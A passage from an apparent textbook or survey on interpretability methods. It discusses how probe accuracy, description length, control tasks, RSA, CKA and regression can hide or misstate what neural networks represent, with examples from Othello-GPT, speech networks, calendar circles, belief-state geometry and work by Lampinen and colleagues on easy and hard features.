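A comparison of fine-tuned models gave more reliable evidence. Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies of the step-1,000 model further, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repetitive statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on prose by Darwin. Their peak probe accuracies were 74%, 75% and 75%, a difference of about one sentence in a test set of 96. Critical noise, corrected for activation size, was 1.37 for the model trained on repetitive statements, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two.

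This is a modest result. The correction removed about two-thirds of the original difference, and the 95% confidence interval for the comparison with the fables runs from 0.01 to 0.91. The experiment used only one fine-tuned model per collection, so part of the difference could come from chance in training. The probes scored the same because accuracy ignores margins and the test set was small. Accuracy was only about 75%, so it had not reached its ceiling.

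Another way to avoid a ceiling is to use harder test items. In the original sentence pairs, a single loaded word such as "betrayed" usually reveals the answer, and a classifier that sees only which words occur can reach 86% accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs in which milder words change the moral meaning of an action, such as lying to protect a brother or to humiliate him. The pairs follow four patterns. A probe trained on three and tested on the fourth can gain little from memorizing words, because the fourth shares almost none of their key words.

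Average accuracy on this test rose from 78% at step 5,000 to about 82% at step 9,000, then changed little. The easier probes had already leveled off at step 4,000. Better test items therefore made it possible to detect, with the same statistic, a change in the network that was not detectable with the original items.

### Description length and control tasks

Two probes with the same final accuracy may have needed very different amounts of data to reach it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difference by treating the probe as a way to transmit labels. A sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender knows the labels. The better the probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits the sender needs.

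One way to calculate the cost is to send the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train a probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to predict the next block. If the probe gives the correct label of item i a probability pᵢ, that label costs −log₂ pᵢ bits, so

description length = −Σ log₂ pᵢ.

Encoding 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels by guessing takes 1,000 bits. Suppose one network's probe guesses on the first 50 labels, then assigns 99% probability to its answers and is right 99% of the time, for a total of about 127 bits. If another network's probe guesses on the first 500 labels and then does equally well, the total is about 540 bits. Both probes end at 99% accuracy, but the property is much easier to learn from the first network's activations.

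Description length is a graded statistic because it uses the probability the probe assigns to each correct label. Voita and Titov found it more informative and more stable than accuracy. They report that accuracy does not substantially favor trained networks over randomly initialized ones, and that it can be similar for real linguistic labels and random ones.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks to deal with the second problem. For part-of-speech tagging, each word keeps the same random tag wherever it occurs, so the probe has to memorize the tags. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the result is a measure called selectivity:

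selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers at similar accuracy on this task. High accuracy from a linear probe is therefore better evidence about the network's activations.

However, selectivity does not remove the ceiling. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used control tasks with networks trained on small formal problems, such as parity (whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones). For parity, control probes were within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline, and real probes scored between 99.97% and 100%. Selectivity was therefore about 50 points for every network. This rules out memorization by the probe, but it cannot show which network separates the classes more widely.

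Low selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested prompting the language model for a property instead of training a separate classifier. The prompting method scored 94.28% on real part-of-speech tags and 74.48% on random ones, making it the least selective method in the study by this measure, but another comparison in the study had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

*Probing via Prompting* attributes the conflict to an assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can learn random tags. But each tag depends on the word it is assigned to, and activations usually contain information about which word that is. High accuracy on the control task may therefore reflect this information in the activations as well as memorization by the probe.

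### Scores that shift past the threshold

A probe can also fail on new data because its threshold no longer fits. Suppose the new inputs have a different format, which adds the same vector c to every activation. The probe's score is w·x + b, so every score changes by w·c. The items keep their order, but many may now be on the wrong side of the threshold.

In the hypothetical example below, the two classes are equally common, the scores in each class have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. On the new data, every score is 3 higher.

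| | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, "no" items | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average score, "yes" items | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| "No" items classified correctly | 93% | 7% |
| "Yes" items classified correctly | 93% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 93% | 53% |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Accuracy falls almost to chance even though the probe separates the classes as well as before. The clearest sign of this problem is that the probe now classifies 97% of the items as "yes". Moving the threshold to 3 restores the original accuracy. If the researcher knows that the two classes are equally common, they can find this threshold without new labels by taking the median score on the new data. Otherwise, they can use a few labeled items to set the threshold and the remaining labeled items to test it.

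The right statistic depends on the claim. The AUROC of 0.98 supports the claim that the network still represents the property along the same direction. But someone who wants to use the probe as an automatic detector with a fixed threshold needs to know about the 53% accuracy.

Shifts can also lower AUROC. If the researcher combines equal amounts of the original and new data from the example, the AUROC falls to 0.87. The "yes" items from the original data have the same average score as the "no" items from the new data, so comparisons between these two groups are at chance. Calculating AUROC separately for each source and averaging the results avoids this problem.

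Differences between groups of items can also make AUROC too high. In the study of written-out reasoning, activations from early in the reasoning led to the correct answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserves any advantage from position. The real probes had a higher AUROC than the controls in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned something beyond position.

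Probes can stay accurate on new content. In the fully trained OLMo-2 1B, the probes for the harder moral sentences averaged 84.8% accuracy on a pattern absent from their training data, close to the 85.8% they reached on new sentences of familiar patterns. A classifier given only the words fell to 59.8% in the same test.

### Labels that combine two properties

A probe can also fail because the researcher labeled the wrong property. A well-known example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and co-authors trained to predict moves in Othello, a game in which black and white take turns. Linear probes did poorly at predicting whether each square was black, white or empty. Nanda and co-authors later relabeled the discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), and linear probes on the same network did well.

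The color of a disc depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Disc belongs to | Color |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | Black |
| Black | Opponent | White |
| White | Player to move | White |
| White | Opponent | Black |

Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. If color is coded as +1 for black and −1 for white, it equals m × t. Suppose the activations encode m and t along separate directions and the four cases are equally common. Color is then uncorrelated with both m and t, so a linear regression gives both zero weight and has an R² of 0. No linear probe can classify all four cases correctly, even though the activations determine the color exactly.

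Real probes can do better than this because they can still recognize empty squares and the four cases are not equally common for every square. But a graded statistic does not solve the problem. RSA and linear CKA between the activations and the color labels would also be close to zero in this example, because they use the same labels and the error is in the labels.

A researcher who suspects such a combination can train separate probes for black's turns and white's turns. "Mine" always means black on black's turns and white on white's turns, so both probes would succeed, with weights of opposite sign on m. A researcher who doesn't know which second property to look for can try a probe with a hidden layer, which can learn the product of m and t.

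*Refit the Probe* used such a nonlinear probe to check a weak linear result. In one group of Transformers, the linear probe scored 0.560 on a two-way depth label at one layer, and the nonlinear probe scored 0.525. The linear probe is therefore less likely to have failed because of a hidden combination of properties.

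## Continuous variables that categories cannot express

The color labels in the Othello example failed because they mixed two properties. Labels can also fail because they are categories. If a network encodes a position, an angle, a degree or a probability, any set of categories must divide the scale somewhere. Two items just on either side of a division are then treated as no more alike than two items at opposite ends of the scale.

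### What the cuts do to each statistic

Suppose a network arranges many items evenly along a line, and a researcher labels them by dividing the line into k equal categories. RSA, computed as the Pearson correlation between the distances and the same-or-different labels, is then

RSA = √(2(k − 1)) / k.

RSA falls from 0.71 with two categories to 0.22 with forty, even though the network encodes position perfectly. RSA is a graded statistic, but one of the two tables it compares here is not graded, as in example A when only the labels were cut.

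The reverse mismatch is much harder to notice. Suppose the network stores only which of k equal categories an item belongs to, while the labels are exact positions. A regression can then do no better than predict the middle of the right category, which gives

R² = 1 − 1/k².

| Number of categories | 2 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA: continuous encoding, hard labels | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
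| R²: encoding in categories, continuous labels | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.99 | Above 0.99 |

Four categories are enough to reach an R² of 0.94, so a high R² shows that the activations contain the approximate position, but not that they vary continuously with it.

When a variable is continuous, how well clusters match the labels depends on where the cuts fall. On an evenly filled line, k-means returns k equal pieces. If the labels have the same boundaries, the ARI is 1 even though there are no gaps between the groups. On an evenly filled ring, the cuts can start anywhere. With four clusters and four equal categories, such as the seasons, the ARI averages 0.56 over all starting points and falls to 0.33 when the cuts are half a category out of place. Two runs of k-means on the same ring can disagree just as much, so comparing several runs is an easy way to check for this problem.

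### Phonemes in speech networks

In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) asked whether networks that process speech encode phonemes, the distinct sounds that make up words. They studied a transformer and a recurrent network that transcribed speech, and another recurrent network that matched spoken captions with photographs. Recurrent networks process their input one moment at a time. The researchers repeated every analysis on untrained copies, because they thought a good method should clearly separate trained from untrained networks.

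One analysis applied RSA to single moments of speech, each a few milliseconds long. Each pair of moments was labeled 1 if both belonged to the same phoneme and 0 otherwise. The correlations were low and differed little between trained and untrained networks.

In another, they pooled the activations over each whole utterance and used a graded similarity between phoneme sequences:

similarity = 1 − (edits that turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence).

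"Cat" and "bat" have three phonemes each and differ by one edit, so their similarity is 0.67. With these similarity scores as labels, RSA clearly separated trained from untrained networks. In the network that matched captions with photographs, the relation between phoneme similarity and the similarity of the network's representations remained after the researchers controlled for visual similarity, so it was not just a result of similar photographs having similar captions.

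The contrast is consistent with hard labels hiding structure, but the length of speech changed along with the labels and could also explain it. The researchers trained probes at both lengths, which helps separate the two explanations.

| | Single moments | Whole utterances |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Same-or-different labels: little separation | Graded labels: clear separation |
| Linear probe | Which phoneme: clear separation in the transformer, weak in the recurrent networks | Whether each phoneme occurs: clear separation |

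The probes for whole utterances used yes-or-no labels and distinguished trained from untrained networks as well as graded RSA did, so graded labels were not necessary at that length. Chrupała and colleagues explain part of the clearer separation for whole utterances by the way untrained recurrent networks mix neighboring moments together, which can make phonemes easier to read from a single activation. Averaging over an utterance pushes the activations toward zero and removes this information. Some of the clearer separation therefore came from a lower score for the untrained network.

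However, length can't be the whole explanation, because in the transformer the probe for single moments did separate trained from untrained networks. Those activations contained phoneme information that came from training, and RSA with same-or-different labels did not detect it. Either the hard labels or RSA's lack of fitted weights could be responsible.

Chrupała and colleagues suggest that RSA was low because few pairs of moments share a phoneme, which makes the labels very unbalanced. If pairs with the same phoneme are more similar than other pairs by one standard deviation, the correlation is 0.45 when half of all pairs share a phoneme, but 0.19 when only 4% do. The imbalance lowers the scores of trained and untrained networks by a similar factor, so the gap between them shrinks too.

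The ABX measure avoids this imbalance. *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language* (2021) describes it as using sets of three sounds, with A and X from the same category and B from another. The score is the share of sets in which X is closer to A than to B. In the example above, it would be about 76%, however rare same-phoneme pairs are. But ABX still uses hard categories, so it does not solve the problem of the cuts.

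The confound with length probably affects other studies too. The survey *Visually grounded models of spoken language* (2021) notes that probes of speech networks usually take one or a few frames, while RSA typically covers whole utterances. A cleaner test would apply RSA to the same single moments twice, once with same-or-different labels and once with a graded similarity between phonemes. For example, /p/ and /b/ differ only in whether the vocal cords vibrate, so the graded version would rate them as similar.

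In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) changed the labels while keeping the network fixed. They applied RSA to the vectors that two language models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, store for each word. Several label tables were hard, such as one with a distance of 0 for words with the same part of speech and 1 for all others. A graded table combined part of speech with tags from the dictionary Wiktionary, with a distance of 0 for words that share both, 0.25 for words that share only the part of speech and 0.5 for words that share only a tag.

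In Pythia, the combined table had the highest correlation of all the grammatical tables. It also contains more information than either source alone, so grading may not fully explain the result. Papadimitriou and Prince warn against treating low correlations with the simple tables as evidence of weak encoding, and recommend comparing these correlations only with each other.

### Latitude, longitude and dates

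Regression has found continuous variables, such as location and date, that no one would expect to form clusters. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the Llama 2 language models tens of thousands of names of places, historical figures and works of art, along with news headlines. They trained linear regressions to predict coordinates or dates from the activation at the last token. The table shows results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters.

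| Predicted quantity | R² on test items | Error | Group left out of training | Error on that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, world | 0.91 | 0.07 | Country | 0.16 |
| Location, United States | 0.86 | 0.12 | State | 0.19 |
| Location, New York City | 0.36 | 0.26 | Borough | 0.43 |
| Death year of historical figures | 0.84 | 0.12 | Century | 0.12 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.11 | Decade | 0.12 |
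| Publication date of headlines | 0.75 | 0.18 | Year | 0.20 |

An item's error is the share of items whose predictions are closer to its true value than its own prediction is, so chance is 0.5.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the R² values could come from categories. If the model stored only which country a place is in, the regression could assign each country its average latitude and longitude and still score well. They therefore trained new probes, leaving out one country at a time, and did the same for the other groups. A probe that relied on unrelated country features could not place a country left out of its training data.

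For dates, leaving out a group changed the error little, which is good evidence against separate categories for centuries or decades. For world locations, the error more than doubled but stayed well below chance. The probes placed unseen countries in roughly the right direction from the others, though not at the right coordinates. This is evidence that the model encodes more than country membership, but Gurnee and Tegmark note that a hierarchy of larger regions could produce the same result. In New York, the error on unseen boroughs was close to chance. The evidence for a continuous encoding therefore varies greatly between rows of the table. Other researchers have since retested these fits on untrained networks.

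k-means would probably have missed these maps. The first several principal components mainly separated types of item, such as cities from natural landmarks, and k-means favors the directions of greatest variation. A researcher who compared its clusters with countries might well have found an ARI near zero. A regression restricted to the largest components also needed more than a few of them to recover locations.

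### Days and dates on a circle

Some variables have no ends. If a researcher numbers the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, ordinary regression treats Sunday and Monday as the two most distant days. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, instead trained a probe to predict two numbers for day d,

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)),

which place the days evenly around a circle. They found the days of the week and the months of the year in calendar order on such circles in several language models.

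Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the position on the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In their early layers, moving an activation to another day's position on the circle, with the rest of the activation set to its average, shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

A circular order does not make the variable continuous, though. Engels and colleagues observed that the days sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. But they found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly toward Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it slightly toward Tuesday. This suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

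*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this interpretation and found little support for it. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day elsewhere.

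When a prompt made two days equally likely, the activation stayed near one of them and moved toward the center of the ring, so these prompts also left the gaps between days empty. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the network represents the days as seven separate states arranged in a circle. The names of the days are separate words, so this result may not extend to continuous quantities such as color.

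K-means would therefore probably recover all seven days from prompts that differ only in the day. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day scattered around their center by 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighboring centers were 0.90 radii apart. If the scatter is normal and equal in both directions of the plane, about a third of the activations would lie closer to another day's center than to their own. After the researchers subtracted the contribution of the preceding text, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii, which would put less than 1% closer to another day's center. If k-means did poorly on the raw activations, the cause would then be context rather than a continuum.

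In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compared hard categories with graded shapes. For each hypothesized structure, they defined the distance between every pair of labels. They then fitted a linear projection of the activations to reproduce these distances and measured the mismatch on new items. In the hard version, the distance was 0 for identical labels and 1 for all others. Other versions placed the labels on a line, a logarithmic line or a circle.

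In language models, a logarithmic line best fitted the activations for durations from one day to four years. When the models were asked who did something first, a circle best fitted the activations for dates in nearly every model. But when the question was who was born in a particular season, hard categories fitted best in every model, even though the prompts gave the same kinds of dates. Whether the activations form groups or a continuum can thus depend on the question.

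The hard categories were at a disadvantage for dates because the projections had only three dimensions, which allow at most four equally distant points. That is enough for the four seasons, but hundreds of separate dates would need hundreds of dimensions. Tiblias and colleagues report similar results with more dimensions. They also note that the scores for different shapes were often close, so they used repeated resampling to choose among them. A fairer test of categories would group the dates by month or season before computing the hard distances.

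### Counts and numbers on curves

To predict where a line ends in text with a fixed line width, a language model has to track how many characters the line already contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. A linear regression on activations from an early layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985.

The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 nevertheless form a twisting curve, not a straight line, and six dimensions contain 95% of the curve's variance. Such a curve gives a high R² as long as the count rises steadily along some direction, so the R² shows that the count is readable but reveals little about the curve's shape.

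On the same data, exact classification accuracy would make the encoding look much weaker than the average size of the errors does. Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 probes, one for each count, which had a typical error of about five characters. If those errors are normally distributed, the probes would get the exact count right only about 8% of the time. Chance is 0.7%, so this would still not be a null result.

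Clustering would probably divide the curve into segments. A sparse dictionary, similar to the sparse autoencoders described earlier, found ten features that respond to successive ranges of counts. Usually two were active at once, and their strengths together approximated the whole curve well. Assigning each token to its strongest feature would discard those strengths and leave only ten groups. Even if each group contained every token from exactly 15 counts, the ARI with the 150 counts would be only 0.11.

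The curve also affects the model's output. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for one count with the average for another, within the six dimensions only, the model's line-break predictions changed accordingly. Removing these dimensions had a large effect only when the next token was a line break.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar curve in Llama 3.1 8B. An ideal helix fitted the character counts with an R² of 0.69, which rose to 0.73 after further training on line breaking. This R² is the share of variation in the activations that the helix explains, so it cannot be compared with the 0.985, which measures how well the activations predict the count.

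*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three language models represent numbers on a generalized helix and use it for addition and subtraction. Each point on a helix has a position along an axis and an angle around it, so two numbers can be far apart along the axis but have the same angle. A single partition could group numbers by size or by angle, but it could not express both relations.

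### Probabilities over hidden states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied an encoding of probabilities. They trained small transformers on sequences from processes with a few hidden states, each of which determines the chances of the next symbol and the next state. An observer who sees only the symbols can't know the hidden state but can assign a probability to each one. These probabilities form a belief state b, and after a symbol x the observer updates it to

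new b = bTₓ / (sum of the entries of bTₓ),

where Tₓ contains the probabilities of moving from each hidden state to each other one while producing x.

With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle. The researchers used linear regression to predict this point from the network's final activations. The predictions reproduced the fractal pattern that the theory implies for one of the processes. The pattern also appeared on new data when they fitted the regression to only 20% of the examples, and it disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

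Suppose a researcher had instead labeled each input with its most likely hidden state. The belief (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) would get a different label from (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), which is only 0.014 away, but the same label as (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which is 0.78 away. A probe for these labels could still do fairly well, but much of its error would come from inputs near the boundaries between labels, and its accuracy would not reveal the pattern inside each third of the triangle. k-means would have no natural boundaries to find there either.

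A second process has only 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next symbol. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations of these states tracked distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The comparison probably favors the belief states somewhat, because the regression that located the representations was fitted to the belief states. But the network distinguished states that predict the same next symbol, which labels based on that symbol would have merged.

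Since this process has a finite number of belief states, clustering with k = 36 might have recovered them if the researcher had combined the activations from all layers. No single layer represented the belief states well, so a null result from the final layer would not have shown that the network as a whole failed to represent them.

### Similarity that fades during training

Hard labels can also hide relations between genuine categories. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on three artificial languages to predict one word from a sequence. In the simplest language, each of 800 sequences describes an object with one of two colors and one of four shapes, and the correct answer is one of eight words such as "red circle". As answers, "red circle" and "red square" are no more alike than "red circle" and "blue star".

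Theory predicts that long training on such answers leads to neural collapse, in which all inputs with the same answer end up at one point and the points for different answers are equally far apart. To test this, the researchers ran RSA with two tables. One listed the number of properties that each pair of inputs shares (0, 1 or 2), and the other listed only whether the pair has the same answer.

The correlation with shared properties rose early in training and came close to 1 in some networks. At epoch 30, after 30 passes through the data, inputs that shared a color or shape produced clearly more similar activations. By epoch 10,000 this pattern had weakened, and the activations had moved toward the equal spacing that theory predicts. The largest networks showed the strongest early similarity and later came closest to equal spacing, so a lack of capacity does not explain the early similarity.

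The two tables correlate with each other at 0.71 in this language, so even a completely collapsed network would score 0.71 on the table of shared properties. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated RSA without the pairs that have the same answer. The correlation still rose early and fell later, which shows that the early similarity extended across different answers.

An ARI against the eight answers could have failed to show the change, because it does not measure how far apart the clusters are. k-means with eight clusters might recover the answers perfectly at both epoch 30 and epoch 10,000. With two clusters, k-means would probably split the early activations by color, which accounts for more variance than any other two-way division. After collapse, every division of the eight answers into two groups of four would be equally good.

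The other two languages resemble natural language more closely, and in them the similarity faded less completely. In one, the answer depends on the classes of a subject and a verb, and some classes are much more common than others. The pattern was clear at epoch 30, and some relations between different answers remained at epoch 10,000. In the other, the answer depends on a word whose position varies with the sentence's structure. The similarity peaked later in this language. It was clear at epoch 200 and still faintly visible at the end, especially in narrow networks. The labels for this language recorded only whether two inputs share a class, so RSA can succeed with hard labels if they describe the right level of similarity.

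These networks saw the same data thousands of times. Large language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times, so it is unclear whether they ever reach the late phase. The word vectors that Papadimitriou and Prince studied offer only a partial parallel. In Pythia, correlations with the simple grammatical tables peaked at about 15% of training and then settled at a lower level, but in OLMo, the correlation with part of speech kept rising.

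## Structure that RSA, CKA and regression miss

A graded statistic can miss a property even when the labels are right. A network may compute the property correctly for every input and use it to produce its answers, while the property accounts for only a small part of the variance in the activations. RSA, CKA and one kind of regression then give about the same score as they would if the property were absent.

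### The direction of a regression

Researchers use regression between a property and a network's activations in two directions. A linear probe predicts the property from the activations. The reverse regression predicts every number in the activation from the property, and neuroscientists often use it to ask how well a variable explains brain activity. As in example B, the probe's R² is Σ rₖ², where rₖ is the property's correlation with principal component k. If λₖ is the variance of the activations along that component, the reverse regression has

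R² = Σ λₖrₖ² / Σ λₖ,

which is the property's variance share. If a component holds 1% of the variance and determines the property exactly, the probe's R² is 1 and that of the reverse regression is 0.01.

Linear CKA between the activations and the property has the same numerator as the variance share but divides by √(Σ λₖ²) instead of Σ λₖ. It therefore equals the variance share times the square root of the effective number of dimensions, (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ². If four dimensions hold nearly all the variance in equal parts, a property with a share of 1% has a CKA of about 0.02.

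A probe avoids this weakness only if its training does not shrink or discard low-variance components. Ridge regression, a common choice when data are scarce, penalizes large weights with strength α. This multiplies the contribution of component k by λₖ / (λₖ + α), where λₖ is the component's variance. With α = 1, a component with variance 25 keeps 96% of its contribution, and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%. If the smaller component determines the property exactly, R² falls from 1 to 0.36, although the sign of the prediction is still right for every item. Keeping only the highest-variance components before fitting the probe can remove the property entirely.

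When a regression uses one network's activations to predict another's, a property that accounts for very little of the first network's variance can still help the prediction, because the regression can give it a large weight. But if the property accounts for very little of the second network's variance, failing to predict it hardly lowers the score.

### A network that learns an easy and a hard feature

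Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested how large these differences in variance share become when a network needs two features equally. They trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to report the value of a single input, and the other had to report whether the sum of four other inputs was odd (the sum modulo 2). The remaining 27 inputs were irrelevant.

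The networks learned both tasks and made no errors on new lists. The researchers then fitted the regression from each feature to the activations of the last hidden layer, which feeds the output units for both tasks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the same experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in these activations and the hard one around 5%.

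A linear probe for the hard feature has to succeed at this layer, because the network's own output unit is a linear readout of the layer. But the top two principal components show two clusters that correspond entirely to the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, while its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. In networks trained on additional easy features, the hard feature was represented in still smaller components.

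The low-variance direction also controls the network's answer. For each feature, the researchers used their regression to predict the activations with the feature present and with it absent, then took the difference. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference reversed the network's answer about that feature on every test item and left its answers about the other feature unchanged, except when they shifted the activations extremely far along the hard feature's direction. Reversing answers about the hard feature took a smaller shift. This fits the variance shares, because if each feature's two values are equally common, a feature with a tenth of the variance has a gap between its values that is √10, or about 3.2, times smaller.

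Single units show the same imbalance. Most respond to the easy feature, and even those that carry information about the hard feature tend to vary more with the easy one. A researcher who labels each unit by the feature that explains most of its activity would therefore assign few units to the hard feature.

### When the most similar networks do different things

The imbalance grows when RSA or CKA compares two networks. Suppose each network represents several independent yes-or-no features along separate directions. If vᵢ is the variance of feature i in the first network and wᵢ its variance in the second, both linear CKA and RSA on squared distances come to

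score = Σ vᵢwᵢ / √(Σ vᵢ² · Σ wᵢ²).

A network might have 50% of its variance on an easy feature, 5% on a hard one, and the rest spread thinly over many directions that no other network shares. Its similarity score would be about 0.995 with a network that represents only the easy feature, and 0.10 with one that represents only the hard feature. Deleting the hard feature would ruin the network's performance on one of its two tasks, but would raise its score with the easy-only network by 0.005.

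Trained networks behave similarly. Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on both an easy and a hard task with networks trained on only one. The two-task networks looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only ones. A researcher relying on these scores might conclude that the two-task networks had never learned the hard task.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that networks trained only on the hard task, from different random starting weights, were not particularly similar even to each other, which the formula does not predict. They also trained networks on pairs of features. Two networks that computed sums modulo 2 could be less similar to each other than each was to a network that only reported single inputs. A likely reason is that a network has to combine individual inputs to compute the sum, so its activations partly reflect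 those inputs, and it can combine them in several ways. The comparison used straight-line distances, but cosine distances gave qualitatively similar results.

This matters for the "noise ceiling" that neuroscientists use to judge models of the brain. They often measure how well one individual's brain activity predicts another's and treat the result as the best score a model could reach. A network that computes only easy features would exceed this ceiling for the hard-task networks, even though it cannot do their tasks. The ceiling is low here because the networks solve the same problem in different ways, with little contribution from noise.

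### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

The order of learning is part of the cause. A linear probe can decode the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. The feature's share of the variance keeps growing long after the network has learned it, and grows most while performance on the hard feature is improving fastest. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

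The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in more than one way. For example, it can determine whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking that at least one is on and that they are not both on, or by detecting "only the first" and "only the second" separately. These methods produce different intermediate results, so the variance used to compute the feature spreads over several directions, and a regression from the final answer captures only part of it.

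To include the rest, the researchers ran the regression from all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs. The gap remained large with simultaneous training but disappeared when the hard feature was trained first, and in some cases the hard feature then had slightly more variance. Closing the gap therefore required both the new regression and the change in training order. However, this regression also counts variance due to each of the four inputs alone. It therefore measures how much of the layer depends on the inputs to the hard feature, including parts that may not help to compute the answer.

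A feature's share also depends on how often the feature occurs. Features present in 10% of the training inputs had smaller shares than equally difficult features present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues point out that rarer features receive fewer effective updates in training. Some of the difference would appear even if both features shifted the activation equally. A feature that is present in a fraction p of inputs and shifts the activation by a fixed distance g has variance g²p(1 − p), so the rare feature would have only 36% of the common one's variance. A low share can therefore reflect the mix of inputs as well as how strongly the network responds.

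When transformers reported several features in sequence, the earlier ones tended to have larger shares in the layer before the output. In sentences generated from a simple grammar, a noun's identity had a much larger share than whether it was singular or plural, probably because the network had many nouns to choose from but only two grammatical numbers.

A hard feature sometimes accounts for more variance than a simple one. In ResNet image networks, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its color, although the networks learned color first. With three objects in each image, color accounted for more. In the small networks, combining Adam, a common training method, with dropout, which randomly switches off units, left the hard feature with slightly more variance by the end of training. A researcher therefore can't correct an RSA score by assuming that hard features always have smaller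 shares of the variance. These networks were small and their data artificial, though Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Fel and co-authors that found broadly compatible patterns in ResNets trained on photographs.

### Whether "bias" is the right word

Lampinen and colleagues say they are sympathetic to the objection that the network is not biased at all. The two features differ in how a network has to compute them, and the difference in variance affects, among other things, how large a disturbance it takes to change an answer. Classifiers they trained on these activations also relied more on the easy feature when both features predicted the label well. Lampinen and colleagues keep the word "bias" because the differences bias the conclusions that researchers draw.

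The bias seems to lie in how people interpret the score. An RSA score of 0.995 between the two-task and easy-only networks would correctly describe how similar the distances between their activations are, but it would be an error to treat it as evidence about which tasks the networks can do.

Giving every direction equal weight would not solve the problem. The network with two outputs needs at most two directions in its last hidden layer, and the rest have no effect on its answers, so the score would mostly reflect irrelevant variation. Interventions provide stronger evidence, but researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with PCA, clustering or regression. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behavior as completely as possible and then looking for what produces each part of it. In their example, this would quickly show that the easy feature can't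 explain the answers about the sum.

They also give homomorphic encryption as an extreme example. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result without decrypting anything. Every step depends on the hidden values, but the scheme is designed to prevent anyone from reading them. Linear probes, RSA and CKA could all fail on such a system. Homomorphic encryption is also too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason to expect trained networks to have more readable representations.

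### How much one can delete before CKA changes

A feature with a small variance share should also be easy to remove without affecting CKA. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested this on BERT, a 2018 language model, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). They deleted principal components from a layer, starting with the smallest, and compared the result with the original. They also trained linear probes on the remaining components to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

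A deletion counted as detectable once it changed the score by more than the dissimilarity between BERT models that differ only in their random starting weights. In the last layer, the probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and chance was 50%.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
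| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |

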